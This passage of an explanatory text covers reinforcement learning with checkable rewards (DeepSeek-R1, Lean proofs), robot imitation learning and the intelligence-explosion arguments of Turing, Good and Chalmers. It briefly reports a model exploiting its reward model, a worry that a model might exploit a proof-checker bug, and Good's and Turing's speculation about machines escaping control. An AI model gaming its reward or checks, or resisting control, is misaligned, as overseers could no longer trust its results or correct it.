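The Chinese company DeepSeek described this kind of training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The team started with a language model that had learned to predict text. They gave it no worked solutions to imitate, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it tried. Instead, they gave it questions with known answers and told it to write out its reasoning before answering. A program rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer in the marked places. For programming problems, the program ran the model's code against a set of tests.

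The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training procedure compared them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards vary. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of the model's eight attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.6. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages. As with the summaries, a penalty stops the model from changing too much at once.

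Rare successes have a larger effect. If only one of the eight attempts is correct, its advantage is about +2.6, but if seven are correct, each gets about +0.4. If all eight fail, they have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. This is one reason the model needs to train on human text first, since a network that produces random text would practically never solve an equation. Go doesn't have this problem, because even a game between two random players has a winner to learn from.

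DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model trained this way, made more than five million attempts over 10,400 updates. On the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong school students in which every answer is a number, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's score, though the best students can get every question right.

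The model's answers also grew longer during training. It began to check its steps and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using "wait" much more often. Nobody had rewarded it for checking its work, so it presumably began to do so because checking led to more correct answers. But people also stop and check their work in writing, so the model may have picked up the habit from human text and learned only when to use it during this training.

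The reward did not depend on whether people could follow the reasoning, and R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same argument. For DeepSeek-R1, a version meant for general use, the team added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. The language reward made the model slightly worse at solving problems.

### From answers to proofs

A bad argument can still end in the right number, so checking only the final number can miss it. Much of mathematics also has no number to check, because the task is to prove a statement. Lean, the language of the Riemann proof, lets a computer check proofs too. A mathematician writes the statement and every step of the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows by Lean's rules. A model can therefore earn a reward for a complete proof without anyone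 reading it.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from this reward, using a version of AlphaZero's method. Its network proposes steps in a proof, a search explores where they lead, and Lean rejects the invalid ones. Training then reinforces the steps that led to finished proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry together reached silver-medal standard, after people had translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof.

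A year later, an OpenAI language model reportedly reached gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems in ordinary prose, without Lean. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*, three former medallists graded its proofs. Weeks earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had called such problems too difficult for AI, partly because "you can't hire enough humans to grade" the prose proofs used in training. OpenAI credited general advances in reinforcement learning but did not publish the method.

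Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that the statement is the one people meant. If the translation into Lean leaves out a condition, the model may be rewarded for proving a much easier theorem.

The kernel can also contain bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had not yet seen an AI agent try this without being asked, but he still built a new checker, con-leche, and formally verified that it was sound.

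### Does the training create new ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that training with checkable rewards mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They compared models before and after this training using a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them on every mathematical test when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

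If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 256, this is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. A model that nearly always fails on a single attempt can therefore look very capable when given 256 attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero.

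| Model | Average score, one attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.5% | 96% |
| Trained | 45% | 50% |

The training rule suggests how a model could lose the ability to solve the second problem. If it makes 16 attempts with a 1% chance of success on each, there is an 85% chance that they all fail and the model learns nothing from the problem. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps shifting the model toward whatever works on those.

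To check whether the base models were just guessing the right numbers, Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions that a base model had solved. In a set of school problems, 24 of 25 questions had at least one sound argument. In the 2024 AIME, five of six did, leaving out one unclear case. The base models also gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". A model that instead learned from a stronger model's solutions did acquire new ways of reasoning.

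One reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. They reported that it solved some problems its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. A curriculum usually starts with easier problems and moves on to harder ones, which would help a model get the early successes it needs to learn from. Yue and colleagues also suggest that more training, and practice over several rounds of interaction, might overcome the limit they found.

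It is also unclear what it means for an ability to be in the base model already. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it completes the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the figure to 95% per step, the model completes the proof about 60% of the time. The base model could already produce every step, but only the trained model can prove the theorem in practice. AlphaGo's move 37 is similar, since imitation alone had made the move possible but very unlikely.

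Yue and colleagues accept that even random text would contain the right reasoning after an astronomical number of attempts, but they reply that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024, which is well within practical limits. This is good evidence that the training they studied added little on the problems they tested. It is much weaker evidence about long proofs, where no realistic number of attempts would be enough for the base model. And a base model's one success in 256 attempts is useful only if something can identify it, so it would help someone with a proof checker more than a student without the answer key.

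### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems, which nobody has solved yet, are a better test of whether a machine can go beyond human knowledge, because its training text can't contain the solutions. According to *FrontierMath*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems designed so that only top experts could solve them. FrontierMath's original problems have known answers and are divided into four tiers, with Tier 4 the hardest. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded these problems, but it developed a later set of open problems independently.

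The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems that are still open. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom, describes a test of AI systems on 68 of them. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting from the 652 that were open. A system has to prove or disprove each problem in Lean, without human help and for no more than $300. One of the five systems tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems, or 3%.

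That is a low score on a very hard test. Bloom chose only problems whose solution, if a person had found it, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI, he estimated that AI had previously solved just three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

OpenAI has claimed far more for a model it has not released. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by the model, in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all of the results came from one AI agent answering one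 prompt, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

These results don't give a success rate to compare with the 3%, because OpenAI has not published the problems that the model failed to solve. It posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The Erdős test also used a different model with a fixed budget, and accepted only complete Lean proofs.

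Some of the claims have also left out what people contributed. In August OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and initially said that nobody had made progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

Progress has still been very fast. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but found a related result along the way. Three months later Alpöge announced the full proof. The mathematician Timothy Gowers said AI had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within 2026, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. The companies have not explained how they trained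 these models, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from checkable rewards.

### What others have verified

The Riemann proof has had the most thorough checks. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, that the code runs without errors and proves exactly this statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Sutherland ran his own checks and published the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November a group at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a version with about 76,000 lines instead of 17 million. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both versions passed his checks.

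An explanation that people can follow is taking longer. Rubinstein used AI models to help write a 265-page guide to the proof, but his draft of 22 November still relied on 13 hypotheses it did not prove outright. Alpöge warned that his account of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

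People also contributed a good deal to the proof. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov had used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge says he replaced that technique with a series of transformations, and he credits Claude with calculating how many were needed.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is less settled. The company announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that a fluid's motion can break down in finite time, with an example in which the speed becomes infinite even though the force acting on the fluid is smooth. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI's 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and that putting it into Lean took 17 more. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean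 proof does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, accused the company of using their ideas, which it denies.

Most of the October manuscripts still need checking. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and it revised 14 others. In late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, in those without a Lean proof.

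Even a valid Lean proof may not support the public claims about it. OpenAI said in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, and described this as part of another Millennium Prize problem. After a committee of physicists released the Lean code, Peter Woit argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem specifically excludes this weak kind of existence proof. He objects to what OpenAI claimed the theorem achieved, which no proof checker could have tested.

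### The era of experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew on successes like AlphaProof's to argue that a system trained on human data can't discover what people don't yet know. They argued that human raters also limit a system because they may not recognise a better strategy, and that a system that acts in the world and learns from the consequences doesn't have these limits. DeepSeek's team similarly wrote that training a model to copy human reasoning limits its performance to the level of the examples.

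The chess experiment showed that a model can surpass every individual it imitates, so the limit on imitation is higher than DeepSeek's team suggests. Silver and Sutton's claim about discoveries is better supported. AlphaGo Zero supports it in Go, and the proofs of 2026 suggest that it may also hold in mathematics. It is much less clear that it holds for work whose results are slow or expensive to check.

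DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero didn't make it good at writing or open-ended questions, where no program can test the answer. For these, the team trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its language models had judged. The team used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because with longer use the model being trained began to exploit the reward model.

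Silver and Sutton would rather base rewards on real consequences, such as a person's heart rate or exam results, than on a judge's opinion of the advice. This would avoid rewarding wrong answers for being persuasive, but consequences take time. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 updates had waited one day for a result, its training would have taken 28 years. The effects of many decisions in medicine or government take years to appear, and other causes also affect the outcome. A measured result can also be the wrong goal, as it was for the owner of Wiener's bottle factory.

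But skills learned on checkable problems may carry over to other work. OpenAI's olympiad model wrote good proofs in prose, although the company said it had not trained the model specifically for the contest. If practice on checkable problems makes a model better at noticing its own mistakes, that should help it write legal arguments too, though someone would still have to judge whether the arguments had improved.

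Mathematics has this problem as well, because Lean doesn't test whether a theorem is interesting or whether anyone can learn from its proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts "AI slop", according to Infobae, while another mathematician thought the ones he had seen cited other people's work better than earlier releases had. Marcus du Sautoy is grateful to AI for helping him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article. The same article quotes a young number theorist in London whose research became simpler because of an OpenAI proof. He is glad to have the result but doesn't know whether anyone understands why it is true.

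## Robots trained on human movement

A model can practise on millions of mathematical problems because a program can check each answer in seconds, but a robot learning to pour tea must physically make every attempt and may break the cup. Developers therefore often start a robot with imitation learning, in which it learns from recorded human demonstrations. What it can learn this way depends largely on what the recordings contain.

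### What a recording contains

The most complete recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. A computer stores the robot's camera images, the positions of its joints and the commands its motors received. A neural network can then learn to predict the commands from the images and joint positions, much as a chess network learns to predict a player's move. But every recording requires a robot and an operator. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) write in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration* that hardware and safety limits also confine this work to laboratories, while people without a robot can record themselves almost anywhere.

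Motion capture records how a person's joints move as she walks or dances. The recording contains no motor commands, because people move with muscles. Engineers first adapt the movement to the robot's proportions, a step called retargeting. Even then, a robot that copies the movement exactly may fall over, because its weight is distributed differently from the person's. It still has to find motor commands that produce the movement and keep it upright.

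Ordinary video is by far the most plentiful source of human movement data and the hardest to use. Software has to estimate where the joints are, and a hand holding a cup hides some of its own fingers. A video of someone picking up an egg doesn't show how hard they squeeze. Robot grippers also often have just two jaws, so they can't copy some hand movements, such as rolling a key between thumb and finger. *WLA³* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of first-person video has good labels for hand movements, and that software's estimates of hand position are still noisy.

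### Why copying drifts

A robot can make mistakes even when it is trained on perfect recordings. If it copies the right action 99% of the time, its chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A robot that updates its commands 50 times a second takes 100 steps in two seconds.

Most small errors would be harmless if the robot recovered from them, but skilled demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so their recordings rarely show a recovery. If the robot's hand is two centimetres to the left of where any demonstrator's hand has been, the network has no example to follow, so its next action is partly a guess and may take the hand further away. Dean Pomerleau met this problem in the late 1980s when he trained a network to steer a van at Carnegie Mellon University. Good drivers stay in their lane, so they rarely show how to steer back into it. Pomerleau therefore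 added altered camera images to the training data, showing the road from off-centre positions, along with the steering that would bring the van back.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad the drift can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each bad step costs 1, and the network makes an error with probability ε in situations that the demonstrator would encounter. Then

robot's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + εT²

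The error is quadratic in T because the robot has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. If ε is 0.1% and the task has 100 steps, drift can cause as many as 0.001 × 100² = 10 bad steps. If the task is twice as long, drift can cause as many as 40.

Corrective demonstrations reduce this. In a method that Ross and Bagnell published with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011, the robot attempts the task itself, and a person then labels the situations it reached with the action it should have taken. The robot trains on these labels too, tries again and gets more corrections. Its data now include its own mistakes and the way back from them. If a single mistake costs at most u steps, the extra cost falls to roughly

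uεT

Here ε is the error rate in situations that the robot itself reaches. If the robot recovers within five steps, u is 5, and the 100-step task has an extra cost of about 5 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.5. Doubling the length of the task only doubles the extra cost. But if the robot makes a permanent mistake, such as dropping the cup at the start, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

Both formulas describe the worst case, and many robots do better. The corrections also come from people, so the method brings a robot closer to its teacher's level but gives it no obvious way to surpass the teacher.

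### Cartwheels from motion capture

In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot that anyone can buy, to sprint, do jumping spins and turn cartwheels by imitating motion capture. A later version of the paper appeared in the journal *Science Robotics*. The training it describes needed only about two and a half hours of human movement, according to Qubit's *Így táncol, sprintel, cigánykerekezik és rugdalózik egy robot, ha emberektől tanul mozogni*.

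The recordings contain no motor commands, so the team used reinforcement learning in simulation to find them. The reward compares the robot's body parts with the person's on four measures: position, orientation, speed and rotation. For each measure, the robot earns

e^(−error/σ²)

The error is the average squared difference from the human movement, and σ sets how much difference to tolerate. A perfect match scores 1, and an error equal to σ² scores 0.37. The program adds up the four scores and subtracts penalties for jerky commands, joints close to their limits and body parts that hit each other.

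This training also teaches the robot to recover when pushes or changes in the floor's friction, both added by the simulation, knock it off the recorded path, as they often do. The robot gets a higher reward if it returns to the path, and an attempt ends when it falls or strays too far. The program counts the failures in each second of the recording and starts more attempts at the difficult parts, so the robot doesn't spend most of its practice on steps it can already do.

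People supplied the movement, and the program learned the motor commands to reproduce it. Nobody could have written those commands just from knowing how to do a cartwheel. But the reward falls whenever the robot departs from the human movement, even if it would run better that way. The robot can learn to do a cartwheel as well as the person did, but this reward does not train it to do a better one.

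The team then trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on the movements the robot had learned. The model builds a movement by gradually removing random noise, and a simple formula can steer this process toward a goal. The formula might favour movements that end near a chosen point on the floor, or penalize those that pass too close to an obstacle. With such formulas, the robot followed joystick commands, walked to chosen points and avoided obstacles without separate training for each task.

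In the later study, 77 people compared the robot's walking and running under BeyondMimic and under the manufacturer's own controller. They judged BeyondMimic's movement more natural in 70.8% of comparisons, Qubit reports. That is good evidence that the movement resembles a person's, but it doesn't show whether the robot could do anything useful.

### Learning from video

*VioLA* (Albaba, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of controlling a robot between two networks. The first takes a camera image and an instruction such as "walk to the yellow couch" and chooses a movement, which it expresses as a short list of numbers. The second, a controller trained beforehand, turns these numbers into joint commands while keeping the robot balanced. Separate networks can translate both human and robot movements into the same kind of list. A recording of a person closing a laptop can therefore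 teach the first network which movement to choose, even though the recording contains no robot commands.

The training data totaled 781 hours, about 93% of it recordings of people. Those recordings lacked the joint readings that a robot would have had at each moment, so the team had a simulated robot act out every human recording to produce these readings. The team also needed labels for the person's body and hand movements, which most online video lacks.

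They then compared three versions on a real Unitree G1, with five attempts at each task. The tasks included movements such as walking, bending and sitting down, and object tasks such as closing a laptop and hanging up a coat.

| Training data for the first network | Movement tasks | Object tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 12 of 30 | Not reported |
| Robots only | 24 of 30 | 33 of 35 |
| People first, then both | 30 of 30 | 31 of 35 |

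The version that learned only from people managed some walking, bending and sitting, but it never succeeded at standing still or raising an arm. Even this version depended on the controller, which could already work a robot's joints. Human data helped most with bending, which accounts for five of the six extra successes. The robot-only version failed at bending all five times.

The robot-only version did slightly better on objects, but the difference was two attempts out of 35, which could easily be chance. It was better at grasping a shampoo bottle, which the version with mixed training sometimes knocked over while reaching for it. Every version failed at a further task, carrying a bottle, in all five attempts. The robot's hand also couldn't sense how hard it was pressing, and human video wouldn't have taught it this.

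Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this kind of contact in *Hand2Robot*. They observe that software often places a filmed hand slightly inside the object it is holding, or slightly away from it. Their method first works out the object's shape and path, then adjusts the hand until the fingers touch the object in plausible places and stay there. It then converts the result into commands for a robot arm with a five-fingered hand.

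They used these commands to train π0.5, an existing robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, on three tasks: placing a vase, opening a box and inserting toast. Each figure below is the average success rate over 60 attempts.

| Demonstrations per task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 human videos | 8.3% |
| 20 robot demonstrations | 48.3% |
| 40 robot demonstrations | 60.0% |
| 60 robot demonstrations | 81.7% |
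| 20 robot demonstrations and 100 human videos | 80.0% |
| The same, with simpler hand tracking | 18.3% |

The human videos were nearly useless alone, but adding them to 20 robot demonstrations helped about as much as adding 40 more robot demonstrations. This may be because the videos show what to do with the vase, and a few robot demonstrations are enough to show how this robot's hand does it. With simpler tracking, the same videos made the robot perform much worse than it did without them. The videos were also unusually easy to convert, because the team filmed people and the robot from the same camera position and recorded depth as well as colour. Phone videos would be harder to convert.

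More data can help even when the labels are poor. Liu and colleagues trained a model partly on how a scene changes from one moment to the next, which doesn't require anyone to label the hand. Its success rate on six real tasks rose from 57.6% to 81.9% as its human and robot training data grew from 5,000 to 20,000 hours. Another model, π0.5, scored 66.2% on the same tasks.

Once a robot has general training, it may need very little new data to perform a new task. *DemoDiffusion* (Park, Bharadhwaj and Tulsiani, 2025) describes a method for robots to imitate a single human demonstration without further training for that task. The method still depends on a model already trained on other robot data, so one demonstration is not enough on its own.

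The computing power needed to learn to control a body may also be falling. VioLA's controller, SONIC, took seven days to train on 128 graphics processors. *SuperMimic* reports a better tracking score than SONIC's after three hours on one processor. If other groups can repeat this, progress will depend less on computing power and more on the supply of good demonstrations.

### Practice after imitation

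A robot that has learned by imitation can improve by keeping its successful attempts and learning from its failures. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the average success rate on seven tasks from 40% to 81% this way. The team, from ETH Zürich, the Technical University of Munich and Microsoft, tested two kinds of robot on tasks such as opening a microwave to take out a drink and putting socks in a drawer.

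They first trained three models on human video. One proposes actions, another predicts each action's result, and the third estimates how close a situation is to success. The action model represents a hand only by the wrist's position and angle and by how far the hand is closed. The same description fits a gripper, since it can also open and close.

The robot then attempts the tasks. When it fails after a mistake it could have recovered from, the program goes back to the point where things went wrong and proposes several different actions. It predicts the result of each, picks the one that seems to lead closest to success and adds it to the training data. This resembles the corrective demonstrations of Ross and his colleagues, except that the program supplies the correction instead of a person. It also resembles AlphaGo's search, but AlphaGo could calculate exactly what position each move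 would produce, whereas the program's predictions may be wrong.

Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 also improves through practice, using a method called RECAP that learns from the robot's own attempts and from corrections by a person who takes over. On five tasks, Chen and colleagues' method succeeded 85.3% of the time, compared with 61.3% for RECAP and 41.3% for imitation alone. But they ran RECAP without the human corrections it was designed to use, so that no method had a person's help. The results therefore don't show which method would do better if RECAP had those corrections.

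Practice clearly improved these robots beyond what they had learned by imitation, but they still did not outperform people, since most adults can take a drink out of a microwave nearly every time.

### When the demonstrator has worse controls

Outdoing a recorded demonstration is easier for a robot than outdoing the person who gave it, because the person may have been working with clumsy controls. For example, in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, Kraus and Kuckling (2026) compared human demonstrations with reinforcement learning on six missions for three small wheeled robots, mostly in simulation. The demonstrator directed the robots with simple commands such as "stop" or "come here".

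The person did better than the trained robots at foraging, in which the robots travel back and forth between two areas. The human demonstrations usually scored above 150, while no attempt by the trained robots reached 100. The person also got a perfect score for keeping the robots still, by telling them to stop, while the trained robots crept forward now and then. But the trained robots did better at moving as fast as possible. The human commands made a robot drive straight until it hit a wall, then stop to turn around. The trained robots drove in circles and hardly ever had to slow down.

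Kraus and Kuckling also trained robots to imitate the human demonstrations. One network classified behavior as a demonstration or a copy, and the robots earned a reward when it mistook a copy for a demonstration. The copies beat the demonstrations in one mission, driving at full speed, because the robots could steer while moving and the demonstrator couldn't. They fell short in four others. At foraging, the robots moved faster than untrained ones but still wandered at random and reached the two areas mostly by accident.

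These robots surpassed their demonstrator because they had better controls and, in part, because they copied him badly, whereas the chess models surpassed their players by leaving out mistakes. A robot that works faster than its teleoperator may have a similar advantage in controls, so the fairer comparison is with a person using their own hands.

### Faster than people, or better at deciding?

Robots have beaten the best human times in running. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, against Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Four days later it won the final in 8.64 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). A robot also ran 400 metres in 38.15 seconds,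 against the human record of 43.03, according to BGR's *Chinese Robot Breaks Usain Bolt's 100m World Record Time* (2026). In April another robot, Honor's Lightning, had run a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, navigating on its own and finishing nearly seven minutes faster than the human record.

Some of this improvement came from changes to the robot's body. Lightning's builders lengthened its legs by 10 centimetres between the half-marathon and the Games, according to The Indian Express' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026). The winning time a year earlier had been 21.50 seconds. The robots were much worse than people at stopping. After the first heat, Tiangong Ultra and Lightning crashed into a thick mat at the finish, and Lightning was carried away on a stretcher.

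Keeping a two-legged machine upright at that speed is an achievement in control. In ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026), Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called it a significant milestone, but he thought that stopping safely, noticing unexpected obstacles and recovering from mistakes were harder and more important. Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, similarly reports that people who build robots consider sprinting the easy part.

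A sprint requires few decisions, since the runner already knows where to go. Winning one is therefore weak evidence that a machine can outthink people. It is also weak evidence about learning from people, because the reports don't cover how the engineers trained the robots.

Drone racing is a better test because both sides can fly the same kind of aircraft. In 2023 Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of its 25 races against three champion human pilots. It had learned mainly by reinforcement learning in simulation, where crashes did no damage, rather than by copying pilots. Like Go, drone racing has a clear goal and can be simulated well on a computer.

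Even so, Swift could react considerably faster than a person, which accounts for some of its advantage. Researchers could test whether it also chose better routes by slowing its reactions to human speed and racing it again. The persuasion experiment included a similar test, in which the AI was limited to human writing speed and lost its lead over the coached debaters.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at checkers and intelligence tests but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving around. This became known as Moravec's paradox, because tasks people find difficult seemed easy for machines, and vice versa. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things well without noticing how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is recent,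 and people still find it hard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also made bodily skill central to his criticism of AI.

Robots can now outrun every person alive on a clear, flat track, so the paradox no longer holds for that kind of movement. It holds much better for tasks done with the hands. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of Erdős's open problems, while VioLA's robot failed every time it tried to pick up a bottle, carry it and set it down upright, a task most six-year-olds could do easily.

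Differences in training data may explain better than evolution does why robots have learned to run more easily than to handle objects. Animals were running long before any of them picked up a bottle, so Moravec's argument seems to predict that running would be the harder skill for a machine. But engineers can simulate a foot on a hard floor fairly accurately and let a virtual robot fall millions of times. Fingers on a soft or slippery object are harder to simulate, and video doesn't record how hard they grip. Language models had a vast supply of human text to learn from.

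If that explanation is right, the gap should narrow as robots gain more experience handling objects, and the improvement from 40% to 81% through practice is encouraging. The gap will probably narrow more slowly than it did in mathematics, because a robot practising on a real microwave is limited by how fast the door opens. China's *People's Daily* reported that robot housekeepers and caregivers were still in the pilot phase at the time of the Games.

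## AI systems that do AI research

A robot learning to open a microwave can practise only as fast as the door moves, but AI research happens almost entirely on computers. Samuel and DeepMind's researchers designed how their programs learned, though they didn't choose the programs' moves. If machines could design learning methods better than people can, each generation of machines could build a better one, and machine ability might grow much faster than people alone could raise it.

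### Turing and Good

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk given on the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society, Turing (1951) predicted that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control. He reasoned that machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. His argument didn't rely on machines designing better machines.

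I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, added that step. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
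3. The machine will therefore be better than people at designing machines. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The next machine can do the same, so there will "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that this machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo has pointed out that people who quote him often leave out this condition. Without the condition, the argument gives no reason to think that people would benefit from anything the later machines invent. Good still thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

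The third step is about what the machine could do, which may differ from what it would do. Good (1962) had already observed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He thought people could avoid this problem by letting the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger. He also wanted there to eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, in case several came into conflict.

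### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument with its assumptions in the open. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that:

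1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban on the research, or a machine that refused to do it would each be a defeater.

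Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that the simulation would be as intelligent as the original. Developers built today's language models without simulating a brain, so the premise could be true even if such a simulation proves impossible.

The third premise is the intelligence explosion. Prinz (2012), a critic, describes it as a simple induction: if there is intelligence of degree n, we can expect degree n + 1, whatever n is. But each improvement might be smaller than the last. If the first machine's successor is 10 points better, the next 5 points and the next 2.5, every machine is better than the one before, yet the total improvement never reaches 20 points. Chalmers therefore needs a further assumption, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to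 design intelligent systems. Much of the later debate is about whether this assumption is true.

Chalmers also describes a separate "speed explosion", in which machines get faster but not necessarily cleverer. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by human-level machine designers. The first doubling takes two years, but the designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits rule this out, but his argument only requires those limits to be far above human ability. In a reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers (2012) still maintained that superintelligence will arrive within centuries unless a defeater intervenes.

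### When the feedback speeds up

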